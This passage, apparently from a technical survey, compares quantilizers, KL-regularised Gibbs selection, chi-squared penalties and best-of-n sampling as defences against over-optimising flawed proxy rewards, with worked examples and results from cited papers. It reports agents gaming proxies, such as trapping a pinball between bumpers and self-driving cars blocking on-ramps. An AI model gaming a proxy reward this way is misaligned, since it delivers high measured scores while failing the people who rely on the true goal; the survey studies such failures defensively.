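The quantilizer achieves the higher score when both rules have the same cap. When they have the same KL divergence, Gibbs selection scores slightly higher, but its cap is almost three times as high. Whatever the distribution of scores, the quantilizer is optimal for a given cap and Gibbs selection is optimal for a given KL divergence. The quantilizer's guaranteed true value is modestly higher here. If the error is non-negative and averages 0.005 under P, the best quantilizer guarantees 0.90, compared with 0.86 for the best Gibbs temperature.

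Two risk measures in finance parallel quantilization and Gibbs selection. Expected shortfall is the average over the worst fraction α of a portfolio's outcomes. Delbaen (2015), in *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"*, discusses the worst average over all distributions whose KL divergence from the original is at most −ln α nats. If "worst" is changed to "highest-scoring" and α is set to q, the first measure is a quantilizer's average proxy score and the second is the score that Gibbs selection achieves at the same KL divergence. The second is never lower, because the quantilizer's distribution is also within the KL limit.

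The cap is the stricter of the two limits. A cap of M limits KL divergence to at most ln M, but a small KL divergence still allows a large increase in one option's probability. For example, raising the one-in-a-million exploit to 1% of draws multiplies its probability by 10,000 but gives a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats.

A designer can impose both limits at once. The rule that maximises E_Q[U] − (1/λ)·KL(Q‖P) without exceeding a cap of M gives each option the probability

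P(y)·min(M, exp(λU(y))/C),

where C makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the same as Gibbs selection on scores clipped at some level, so the clipping described in the previous section is the optimal way to combine the two.

### Ranks and magnitudes

In the three-type example, where 90% of options are ordinary, 9.9% are good and 0.1% are exploits, the quantilizer does much better than Gibbs selection at its best temperature.

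| Rule | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | E[U] | E[V] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.198 | 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 1.10 | −0.10 |
| Gibbs selection, λ = 1.38 | 0.687 | 0.301 | 0.012 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The quantilizer with q = 0.1 and Gibbs selection at λ = 1.38 pick exploits about equally often, but the quantilizer picks a good option 99% of the time and Gibbs selection only 30%. Gibbs selection can shift more probability from ordinary options to good ones only by raising λ, which multiplies the odds of an exploit against a good option by the same factor as the odds of a good option against an ordinary one. The quantilizer keeps the odds of a good option against an exploit above its cut-off at 99 to 1, as they were under P.

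The choice of q = 0.1 is especially favourable to the quantilizer because the cut-off falls exactly between the good options and the ordinary ones. Still, any q between about 0.014 and 0.49 does better than the best temperature in this example. Below q = 0.011, the average true value is negative.

Suppose the exploit's proxy score is 20 instead of 2, and its true value is still −10. Gibbs selection at λ = 1.4 then picks something other than the exploit about once in a billion draws. Lowering λ doesn't help, because the covariance between score and true value under P is now −0.11. Average true value therefore falls as soon as λ rises above 0, and the best choice is no selection at all. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 is unaffected because the exploit already had the highest score, so the ranking is the same and average true value is still 0.89.

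Gibbs selection can have this protection too if it uses ranks as scores. Let R(y) be the probability that a draw from P scores no higher than y. If the scores have a continuous distribution, R is uniform between 0 and 1 under P, and the cap is λ/(1 − e^(−λ)), or about λ for large λ, whatever the original scores were. Ties can only lower the cap. In the three-type example, this version of Gibbs selection reaches a true value of 0.88 at λ = 90, nearly as much as the quantilizer, with a cap of only 11. Nearly all of the quantilizer's advantage in the example therefore comes from its use of ranks rather than its sharp cut-off. The exploits eventually take over as λ grows, but slowly enough that the true value is still 0.71 at λ = 1,000.

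In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) trained language models in this way for a different reason. They wanted to fit a model directly to the Gibbs distribution, which requires knowing Z. Estimating Z from samples is infeasible when rare high scores dominate it. For Gaussian scores with a standard deviation of 1 and λ = 10, they estimated that this would take about 10^40 samples. With ranks, Z is (e^λ − 1)/λ. To find an answer's rank, they generated other answers to the same prompt from the starting model and counted how many scored no higher.

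The method raised one 8-billion-parameter model's average pass rate on LeetCode programming problems from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO, a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. So switching to ranks need not make training less effective. However, the experiments don't show how well ranks protect against exploits. The trained models were less biased towards long answers than those trained with DPO, but so were models trained with REBEL, which uses differences in raw reward, so ranks can't be the explanation.

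Best-of-n selection also depends only on ranks. It makes an answer of rank R about n·R^(n−1) times as likely as before, so its cap is n. For large n, it is almost the same rule as Gibbs selection on ranks with λ = n.

Because a quantilizer ignores the magnitudes of proxy scores, it loses value when those magnitudes carry real information. If the option that scores 20 also has a true value of 20, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 still picks it only one time in a hundred, for an average true value of 1.19. Gibbs selection at λ = 1.4 averages almost 20.

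The case of Gaussian scores with independent Gaussian error is less extreme, and closer to what researchers have measured in the upper tails of reward models. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from P and raises the average proxy score by 2.67 standard deviations. At the same KL divergence, Gibbs selection raises it by 3.03, and Gibbs selection on ranks by about 2.85. True value makes up the same fraction of the increase under all three rules, because an option's expected true value is a linear function of its score. Gibbs selection therefore gains about 14% more true value than the quantilizer. To match that gain, the quantilizer would need q of about 0.003, which gives a KL divergence of nearly 5.8 nats.

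In the Gaussian case, the average-error assumption gives no guarantee for ordinary Gibbs selection, because the density cap is infinite and a non-negative error with a tiny average under P can have an enormous average under G. The better method therefore depends on what the designer can plausibly assume about the error. If the error has light tails with a known width, KL divergence limits the damage, and Gibbs selection achieves the highest expected proxy reward for a given divergence. If the designer knows only that errors are small on average, a quantilizer is better because its density cap is finite.

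### When the proxy can also underrate options

The quantilizer's guarantee so far assumes that the error is never negative. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, asks what happens without that assumption. In his "robust reward problem", an agent receives a proxy reward and a set of human demonstrations, which serve as the base distribution. The demonstrators may make mistakes that the proxy misses, but the average error across the demonstrations is at most k. The aim is to find the rule with the best worst case over all errors that satisfy this condition. The answer depends on how far the proxy can be wrong in each direction:

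| Further limit on the error | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| Never below −c | Quantilizer | E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Never above c | Maximisation or imitation, whichever guarantees more | max U − c, or E_P[U] − k |
| None | Imitation (q = 1) | E_P[U] − k |

The first row follows from applying the original guarantee to X + c, which is never negative. With uniform scores and k = 0.005, letting the proxy underrate options by up to 0.05 lowers the best guarantee from 0.90 to 0.72 and raises the best q from 0.1 to 0.33. The guarantee weakens this much because slightly underrating most ordinary options can keep the average error below k even when a few options have very large positive errors.

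In the second row, the proxy never overrates an option by more than c. Maximisation is then fairly safe, for the reason given earlier for small errors, and a quantilizer offers no better guarantee than the better of the two extremes. (Carey's theorem states that no rule can beat either extreme, which is too strong, since maximisation can guarantee more than imitation. His proof supports the weaker claim.)

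The third row is the most worrying for quantilizers, because if errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, every rule except imitation has an unlimited worst case. MIRI's post mentions an example where ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low value. These balance out under P, but selection may keep the low-value actions and drop the high-value ones. A designer can avoid the problem by finding a bound on the average *overrating*, which counts negative errors as zero. The quantilizer's guarantee then holds unchanged, because underrating only makes the selected options better than they look. This bound may be hard to get, and it will be too large to be useful if ordinary actions often have huge unseen consequences.

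Carey also warns against some rules that look similar to Gibbs selection. An agent that picks the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy reward and resemblance to the demonstrations may put all its probability on an action that has almost none under P. Its density cap is then very large, or infinite with a continuum of actions. Gibbs selection also trades off reward against closeness to P, but it spreads probability over many actions, so its cap is finite when scores are bounded.

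### Tests in simple games

Carey tested quantilizers in three games with deliberately flawed rewards. For each value of q, from 0.5 down to 0.01, he trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction q of human play, ranked by proxy reward. He compared these networks with one that imitated all the human play and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy.

| Game | Proxy reward | True reward | Human games | What the maximiser did |
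|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The maximiser got a high proxy reward and a low true reward in all three games, and the quantilizers beat it in each one. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, but those with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines therefore holds in all three games only against the maximiser.

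The results also don't match the theory. Only Video Pinball met the conditions for the guarantee, yet quantilization worked best in Hopper. The amount of data may be part of the reason. With q = 0.01, the network learned from about 38 games in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, lowering q didn't clearly raise even the proxy reward, which suggests that the trained networks were poor approximations of a quantilizer. The experiment is therefore a weak test of quantilization itself, although anyone who used quantilizers in practice would face the same difficulty.

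Carey did not test Gibbs selection, but Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, compared a quantilizing agent with a softmax agent, which chooses each move with probability exponential in its estimated long-run reward. Their quantilizing agent, which differs slightly from Taylor's, explores every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. If at most a fraction f of states have faulty rewards and high rewards are plentiful, the agent's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most 1 − (1 − √f)². For f = 0.1%, that is about 6% of the reward scale.

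They tested both agents on a small grid. One faulty tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, up to four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and most other tiles had a true reward of 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps, with a threshold of 0.2 for the quantilizing agent.

| Goal tiles | Softmax agent | Quantilizing agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
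| 2 | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.74 |

This result is weaker evidence for quantilizers than it looks, because the agents differed in more than the selection rule. The quantilizing agent chose among tiles, so with one goal tile it had an even chance of avoiding the faulty one. The softmax agent chose among moves, at a single temperature, and could keep returning to the faulty tile.

Everitt and colleagues also give a theoretical example with the same difficulty. One action leads to a good state with a reward just under 1, and many other actions lead to a faulty state where the reward appears to be 1. A softmax agent nearly always ends up in the faulty state because so many actions lead there, while their quantilizing agent picks each state half the time. But a quantilizer that chose among the actions would fail just as badly as the softmax agent, and at a moderate λ, Gibbs selection between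 the two states would also pick each about half the time. The outcomes differ because the softmax agent's base distribution is uniform over actions, while the quantilizing agent's is uniform over states.

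## Would a chi-squared penalty do better than KL divergence?

If a designer knows only the proxy's mean squared error on ordinary output, a chi-squared penalty gives a guarantee that a KL penalty can't give. In experiments, the chi-squared penalty helps most when the proxy is poor or the penalty is too weak. In other cases, the two often do about equally well.

### A bound from the mean squared error

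Developers usually fit a reward model to ratings of a language model's ordinary answers, so the quantity they can most easily estimate is its mean squared error under the base distribution,

ε² = E_P[X²].

The chi-squared divergence of Q from P is

χ²(Q‖P) = Σ P(y)·(Q(y)/P(y) − 1)² = Σ Q(y)²/P(y) − 1.

(Some papers use half of this.) By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. Applied to the average error after selection, this gives

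E_Q[X] = Σ P(y)·(Q(y)/P(y))·X(y) ≤ ε·√(1 + χ²(Q‖P)).

In the earlier case of one exploit in a million with an error of 10,000, ε is 10. Raising the exploit's probability to 1% gives a chi-squared divergence of about 100, so the bound on the average error is 100.5, and the actual average is 100. The KL divergence for the same change is only 0.08 nats.

KL divergence and ε together can't give any such bound. Suppose the exploit has probability p and an error of ε/√p, which keeps the mean squared error at ε² however small p is. To raise the average error to K, selection must raise the exploit's probability to K√p/ε, at a cost of about

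(K√p/ε)·ln(K/(ε√p)) nats.

This goes to zero as p shrinks, while the chi-squared divergence stays near K²/ε².

If errors can't exceed 1, a KL limit bounds the average error, but the bound hardly tightens as the proxy improves. With a mean squared error of 0.0001, a KL divergence of one nat can raise the average error to 0.16. Cutting the mean squared error by a factor of 10,000 reduces that figure only to 0.07. Under a chi-squared limit of 1, the same improvement in the proxy lowers the bound from 0.014 to 0.00014.

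Squaring the error also treats underrated and overrated options alike. The bound therefore covers the case where the quantilizer's guarantee failed, in which many slightly underrated options offset a few greatly overrated ones.

### The chi-squared rule

The rule that maximises

E_Q[U] − (β/2)·χ²(Q‖P)

multiplies the base probability of option y by

Q(y)/P(y) = max(0, (U(y) − c)/β),

where c makes the probabilities sum to one. The ratio is linear in the score because the penalty is quadratic. Raising an option's ratio w slightly adds U and costs β(w − 1), so at the optimum U − β(w − 1) is the same for every option that keeps some probability. Gibbs selection makes the ratio exponential in the score instead. For weak selection the two rules nearly coincide, with β = 1/λ. For strong selection they differ enormously. If scores range from 0 to 1 and β = 0.05, the chi-squared rule makes no option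 more than 21 times as likely as before, whereas Gibbs selection at λ = 20 can multiply an option's probability by up to about 485 million.

In the three-type example, ordinary options score 0, good options score 1 and exploits, with a true value of −10, score 2:

| Rule | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | E[U] | E[V] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs, λ = 1.38 (its best) | 0.687 | 0.301 | 0.012 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
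| Gibbs, λ = 3 | 0.273 | 0.604 | 0.123 | 0.85 | −0.62 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.2 | 0.446 | 0.544 | 0.010 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.101 (its best) | 0 | 0.980 | 0.020 | 1.02 | 0.78 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.01 | 0 | 0.891 | 0.109 | 1.11 | −0.20 |

The chi-squared rule can exclude the ordinary options while favouring an exploit only twice as much as a good option. It still over-optimises if β is too small.

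Its best setting here is no accident. As long as every option keeps some probability, c equals E_P[U] − β, and substituting this into the rule gives

E_Q[V] = E_P[V] + Cov_P(U, V)/β.

The covariance is measured on ordinary output, so it stays fixed as selection gets stronger. If it is positive, true value rises linearly until some option's probability reaches zero, which happens at β = 0.101 in the example. Gibbs selection has no such safe range, because the covariance that determines its effect changes as soon as λ rises.

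The advantage disappears if the exploit scores 20 instead of 2. The covariance on ordinary output is then negative, so the chi-squared rule lowers true value from the start, as Gibbs selection does. The two rules also perform similarly when scores have no rare outliers. With scores uniform between 0 and 1, Gibbs selection at λ = 10 has an average score of 0.90 and a chi-squared divergence of 4. The chi-squared rule averages 0.91 at the same divergence.

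### What the rule guarantees

The product ε·√(1 + χ²) is at most (β/2)(1 + χ²) + ε²/(2β) for any β, so

E_Q[V] ≥ E_Q[U] − (β/2)·χ²(Q‖P) − β/2 − ε²/(2β).

The chi-squared rule maximises this floor, just as Gibbs selection maximises the floor based on the exponential moment of the error. The floor also shows how the rule compares with any other rule Q*. Write C* = 1 + χ²(Q*‖P), which the literature calls the coverage coefficient of Q*. A rule that always gives an answer with a base probability of 1% has C* = 100, and a low C* means that ordinary output already contains plenty of what Q* would choose. Applying the squared-error bound to Q* as well, the chi-squared rule's true value falls short of that of Q* by at most

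ε√C* + (β/2)·C* + ε²/(2β).

With β = ε/√C*, this is 2ε√C*. So the rule does nearly as well as any alternative that the base distribution covers well, even if the proxy is badly wrong about options the base distribution rarely produces.

### A case where no single temperature works

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove a guarantee of this form for language models trained on human comparisons. They also construct a case in which KL regularisation does much worse at every temperature. It has these premises:

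1. There are two equally common prompts, each with four possible answers. The base distribution gives answer A half the time, answers B and C with probability 1/(2n) each, and answer D the rest of the time.
2. On the first prompt, A has a small value ζ and the others are worthless.
3. On the second prompt, A is worth 1/2, B is worth 1, and C and D are worth nothing.
4. The developer knows all of this except which of B and C is the good one on the second prompt, and has n comparisons between pairs of ordinary answers from which to find out.
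5. None of the comparisons for the second prompt includes B or C. For large n, this happens about 37% of the time.
6. The data then fit both possibilities equally well, and the developer's method settles on the wrong one. The proxy gives C a score of 1 and B a score of 0.

Nobody could expect to find B here, but a system that always answered A would do reasonably well, and its coverage coefficient is only 2.

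If λ is at least 2 ln n, Gibbs selection on the second prompt gives the worthless C at least as often as A, so it loses at least about half of A's value. If λ is below 2 ln n, C is less of a problem, but selection is too weak on the first prompt, where the proxy is perfectly accurate. With ζ = ln 2/(2 ln n), the system gives A at most two thirds of the time on that prompt. The average shortfall is then at least a constant divided by ln n, so halving this bound requires squaring the number of comparisons. The chi-squared guarantee shrinks like 1/√n, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it.

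The gap is already wide at n = 10,000. The best single temperature, about λ = 9.4, gives an average true value 0.013 below that of always answering A, while the chi-squared rule with β = 0.01 falls short by 0.0007.

The construction relies on using one temperature for both prompts. On the second prompt alone, Gibbs selection at λ = ln n has a shortfall of only about 1/√n, and on the first prompt λ can be as high as the developer likes. KL regularisation fails at every temperature here because no single λ suits both a prompt where the proxy is reliable and one where it isn't. A developer who knew where the proxy was reliable could set λ separately for each prompt and avoid most of the loss.

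For training, Huang and colleagues propose χPO, which changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probability, χPO uses the ratio plus its logarithm. The logarithm stays because the derivation needs every answer to keep some probability. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise online posts, and a stronger model, GPT-4o, judged how often its summaries beat reference summaries:

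| Penalty weight | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting for DPO (first row), the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error, but χPO loses far less performance at bad settings. Part of this advantage comes from a stronger penalty, since the same weight keeps χPO much closer to the starting model. The comparison also slightly favours χPO because its developers tuned two extra parameters. In five of the six settings, they replaced the probability ratio with its fourth root to make training more stable, so the experiment mostly tests a penalty between KL and chi-squared.

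### Choosing among sampled answers

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, several of the same researchers (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) apply the idea to a model that is already trained. They ask how far a system falls short of a good comparison rule if it can only sample answers, score them and look up their probabilities, and they call this shortfall regret. They show that, for any method and any C* of at least 16 that the base distribution allows, some combination of proxy and true value forces a regret of at least ε√C*/4. More computation can't remove this regret, because the samples, scores and probabilities don't contain the information needed. The ideal chi-squared rule, at 2ε√C*, is within a factor of eight of this limit.

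Best-of-n does worse than the chi-squared rule. Its density cap is n, so 1 + χ² is at most n and the average error is at most ε√n. Best-of-n can nearly reach this bound. If an exploit has probability 1/n and an error of ε√n, best-of-n samples it about 63% of the time and picks it if it scores highest among the samples. But n must also be large enough for a good answer to appear among the samples. With the best choice of n, regret shrinks like ε^(2/3), compared with ε for the chi-squared rule. Ignoring other factors, an ε of 0.001 gives a regret of 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the chi-squared rule. Increasing n further weakens the guarantee and can lower the true value.

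Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the amount of sampling from the strength of selection:

1. Sample N answers from the base distribution and score them.
2. Find the cut-off c at which the average of max(0, (U − c)/β) over the sample is 1. This only requires sorting the scores and dropping the lowest ones until the equation balances.
3. Go through a fresh sample of answers, accepting each with probability max(0, U − c)/(U_max − c), where U_max is the highest possible score.
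4. Return the first answer accepted. If there is none, return one more ordinary draw.

For example, suppose the sampled scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the highest possible score is 1 and β = 0.1. The cut-off is then 0.5. An answer that scores 0.8 is accepted with probability 0.6, one that scores 0.6 is accepted with probability 0.2, and the other two are never accepted. The 0.8 answer is therefore three times as likely to be accepted as the 0.6 answer, compared with 7.4 times under Gibbs selection at λ = 10.

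The regret bound has the same three terms as the bound for the ideal rule, up to constant factors, and it holds for every sufficiently large N. Performance may still decline as N grows if it starts out better than the bound guarantees, but it can't fall below that guarantee. The number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to the score range divided by β. Sampling from a Gibbs distribution by the same accept-or-reject method can take a number of samples exponential in that ratio.

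They tested the method on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), college mathematics and chemistry (from MMLU) and harder mathematics problems (MATH). The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from the base model, Mistral-7B, with the smallest and largest of their four reward models.

| Task | Smallest, chi-squared | Smallest, best-of-n | Largest, chi-squared | Largest, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
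| GSM8K | +4.2 | −12.1 | +53.2 | +63.7 |
| MMLU | +1.3 | −1.7 | +24.6 | +22.2 |
| MATH | +10.3 | −20.1 | +91.4 | +102.1 |

With the small reward model, the chi-squared method turned a loss into a gain on both GSM8K and MATH. With the large one, best-of-n did clearly better on GSM8K, and the differences on the other two tasks were within the margin of error. The table also gives the chi-squared method an advantage, because Huang and colleagues report it at its best β but fix n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They find that best-of-n does about as well when n is also well chosen.

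They attribute this to the tasks, where an answer is either right or wrong. The ideal rule then draws from the base distribution restricted to correct answers, which raises the probability of each correct answer by the same factor. Theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal in this case. The experiments do not include the harder test of grading whole proofs for quality.

### When the proxy is known only to correlate with true value

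*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from correlation instead of squared error. Its agents act over many steps, so P is now the distribution of situations and actions that a base policy produces, where a base policy is an existing way of behaving, such as typical human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive under P. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. This definition excludes rewards that were never related to the goal and gives a clear threshold for failure.

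Let u and v be the proxy and true rewards, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under P. The difference u − r·v has mean 0 and variance 1 − r², so the Cauchy–Schwarz argument gives

E_Q[v] ≥ (E_Q[u] − √((1 − r²)·χ²(Q‖P)))/r.

An agent is therefore certain to beat the base policy if its gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations, exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²). With r = 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 4, the gain must exceed 1.2. Training can aim for this by subtracting a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward, but an agent may be unable to reach the threshold in a given environment.

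The divergence in this bound compares the situations that the two policies reach. The usual KL penalty compares only their choices within each situation, and small differences in choices can lead to very different situations over many steps. Suppose a base policy has a 0.1% chance of permanently leaving a safe region at each step, and a new policy has a 1% chance. The KL divergence between their choices is only 0.014 nats per step, but after 100 steps the chance of having left is 63% under the new policy and 10% under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

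They trained agents in five environments with flawed proxies. In the traffic simulator, for example, self-driving cars rewarded for average speed learned to block the on-ramps to keep highway traffic moving freely. They estimated how far an agent had strayed from the base policy by training a second network to distinguish the agent's situations and actions from the base policy's. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

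| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose control | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on situations and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
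| Chi-squared on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

What the penalty measures usually matters more than which divergence it uses. In glucose control, penalising the situations reached accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and switching from KL to chi-squared added little. Chi-squared made a large difference only in the gridworld, a toy problem about watering tomatoes. In the chatbot experiment, its advantage was smaller than the spread between runs. In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on situations alone scored −10.24, better than any chi-squared penalty. Chi-squared did tend to work over a wider range of penalty weights, which matters because in practice nobody can use the true reward to pick the best weight.

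Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that this method trusts one particular proxy and gives only a weak guarantee against the worst true reward consistent with it. They train an agent to maximise its reward in that worst case, which they work out exactly:

E_Q[v] ≥ r·E_Q[u] − √(1 − r²)·√(χ²(Q‖P) − E_Q[u]²).

The new term E_Q[u]² removes the part of the divergence needed to raise the proxy reward, so the penalty applies only to the rest. With r = 0.9, a proxy gain of 2 and a chi-squared divergence of 6, the guaranteed gain in true reward rises from 1.04 to 1.18 standard deviations.

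The criticism is right about the size of the guarantee, but both bounds become positive when E_Q[u]² exceeds (1 − r²)χ², so they certify the same agents as better than the base policy. In experiments, Liu and colleagues report higher worst-case reward than the earlier method in every environment, which is what their agents were trained to achieve. They also report higher and steadier average reward across a wide range of correlations. One variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so its worst-case weights show which features the agent is most vulnerable to.

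### What the penalty costs, and when KL is enough

With a chi-squared penalty, the designer still has to know something about the error. The ideal β depends on ε and on the coverage of the best comparison rule, which nobody knows in advance. Setting β = ε removes the need to know the coverage, but the regret can then grow with C* instead of √C*. The correlation-based methods also require the designer to know r. Rare exploits make all of these quantities hard to estimate. In the three-type example, the exploits account for the whole mean squared error of 0.144, and a sample can easily miss them.

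The bounds are also worst-case, and often far from the actual values. At β = 0.101 in that example, the squared-error bound guarantees only that true value is at least −0.19, when it is in fact 0.78. The density cap and the average error give a much better guarantee, as they did for Gibbs selection. The cap is 19.8, so true value is at least 1.02 − 19.8 × 0.012 = 0.78. A designer who can bound the average error from above therefore has less need of the squared-error bound.

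KL is enough when the error has light tails of a known width, the condition under which Gibbs selection has the best worst case. In the earlier example with Gaussian scores, σ = 0.5 and λ = 2, the KL bound on the average error was 1, whereas the chi-squared bound, with ε = 0.5, is 3.7.

KL is also enough when selection is weak compared with the range of the scores. If scores span a range R, the density cap of Gibbs selection is at most exp(λR), so the average error is at most ε·exp(λR/2). This bound is 1.65ε when λR = 1 and 148ε when λR = 10.

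A developer who wants stronger selection in a single choice can keep the KL penalty and replace the scores with their ranks. If there are no ties, 1 + χ² is about λ/2 for large λ, so the average error is at most about ε·√(λ/2). At λ = 10 this bound is about 2.2ε, whatever the range of the original scores.

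## What have experiments with language models found?

In experiments, selecting at a finite temperature has modestly improved results when the proxy is poor and slightly worsened them when it is good. Drawing fewer answers may help as much. In the best-known training experiment, a KL penalty acted much like stopping early. Almost all of this evidence concerns approximations, because exact Gibbs selection over whole texts usually takes too much computation.

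### Why exact selection is out of reach

To compute the Gibbs probability of a text, a program needs Z, a sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens. Writing the text one token at a time doesn't avoid the problem because, as Khalaf and colleagues point out, the correct probability of the next token depends on the average of exp(λU) over every possible continuation.

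A program can sample exactly from the Gibbs distribution without computing a sum. It draws ordinary answers one at a time, accepts each with probability exp(λ(U − U_max)), where U_max is the highest possible score, and returns the first one accepted. The average number of draws is exp(λU_max)/Z, which is the density cap M. If nearly all ordinary answers score about 0.5 and the maximum is 1, selection at λ = 40 can take up to about 485 million draws on average.

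### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n fixes the number of draws in advance:

1. Draw n answers independently from the base distribution P.
2. Compute the proxy score of each.
3. Give each answer the weight exp(λU) and divide by the sum of the n weights.
4. Pick one answer at random with the resulting probabilities.

P doesn't appear in the weights because the answers are already drawn from it. If four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their chances of being selected at λ = 10 are 0.2%, 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.5%. At λ = 0 the method returns ordinary output, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-n.

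With enough draws, the method approaches the exact Gibbs distribution G. Rowan and Khisti (2026), in *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference*, give a bound that can be written as

KL(G‖Q_n) ≤ ln(1 + χ²(G‖P)/n),

where Q_n is the distribution of the answer that soft best-of-n returns. When scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and λ = 10, χ² is 4, so a hundred draws bring the divergence below 0.04 nats. If G almost always picks an exploit with a base probability of one in a million, χ² is about a million, and the bound is small only when n is much larger than that. With fewer draws, the approximation fails, but the failure protects the user because most samples don't contain the exploit.

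### No answer becomes more than n times likelier

That protection holds at every temperature. By symmetry, the chance of returning answer y is n times the chance that the first draw is y and the rule picks it:

Q_n(y) = n·P(y)·E[exp(λU(y)) / (exp(λU(y)) + Σ exp(λU(Y_j)))],

where the sum runs over the other n − 1 draws Y_j. The fraction inside the average can't exceed 1, so Q_n(y) ≤ n·P(y).

Soft best-of-n therefore has a density cap of n, and the quantilizer's guarantee applies with n in place of 1/q. Exact Gibbs selection has no such cap when scores are unbounded. In the earlier example, where one output in a million is an exploit with an error of 10,000, soft best-of-n with 100 draws picks the exploit at most once in 10,000 selections. Exact Gibbs selection picks it half the time at λ = 0.0014.

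If scores span a range R, each of the other weights is at least exp(−λR) times the weight of y. The cap then tightens to

n / (1 + (n − 1)·exp(−λR)),

which is never above n or exp(λR). With n = 100 and λR = 2, it is 6.9.

A designer can therefore limit over-optimisation by raising the temperature or by drawing fewer answers, and the two don't work equally well. In the three-type example, with its ordinary options, good options and rare exploits worth −10, they compare as follows:

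| Rule | Chance of an exploit | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Gibbs selection, λ = 1.38 (its best) | 1.2% | 0.18 |
| Soft best-of-100, λ = 1.6 (its best) | 1.5% | 0.19 |
| Best-of-100 | 9.5% | −0.05 |
| Best-of-22 (the best n) | 2.2% | 0.66 |

When selecting from 100 answers, raising the temperature prevents the loss caused by always taking the highest-scoring one, but taking the highest-scoring of only 22 answers works far better. A temperature low enough to favour good answers over ordinary ones also favours exploits over good answers, whereas a small sample usually contains no exploits.

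Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, whose only setting is μ. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many answers and returns the one with the highest score. An answer of rank x, from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest), becomes (μx + 1)·exp(μ(x − 1)) times as likely, so no answer becomes more than μ + 1 times as likely, which is also the average number of answers generated. When scores are uniform, best-of-Poisson is within 0.007 nats of the Gibbs distribution with the same average score. Because best-of-Poisson uses only the order of the scores, it approximates Gibbs selection on ranks, not on the original scores.

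### Tests with a known fault and with a "gold" model

In the first of two tests of these methods, Khalaf and colleagues had Pythia, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, write 60,000 responses to a single summarisation prompt. A reward model gave each one a proxy score. The researchers defined the true value themselves. It equalled the proxy score for most responses, but among the top few percent it fell as the proxy score rose.

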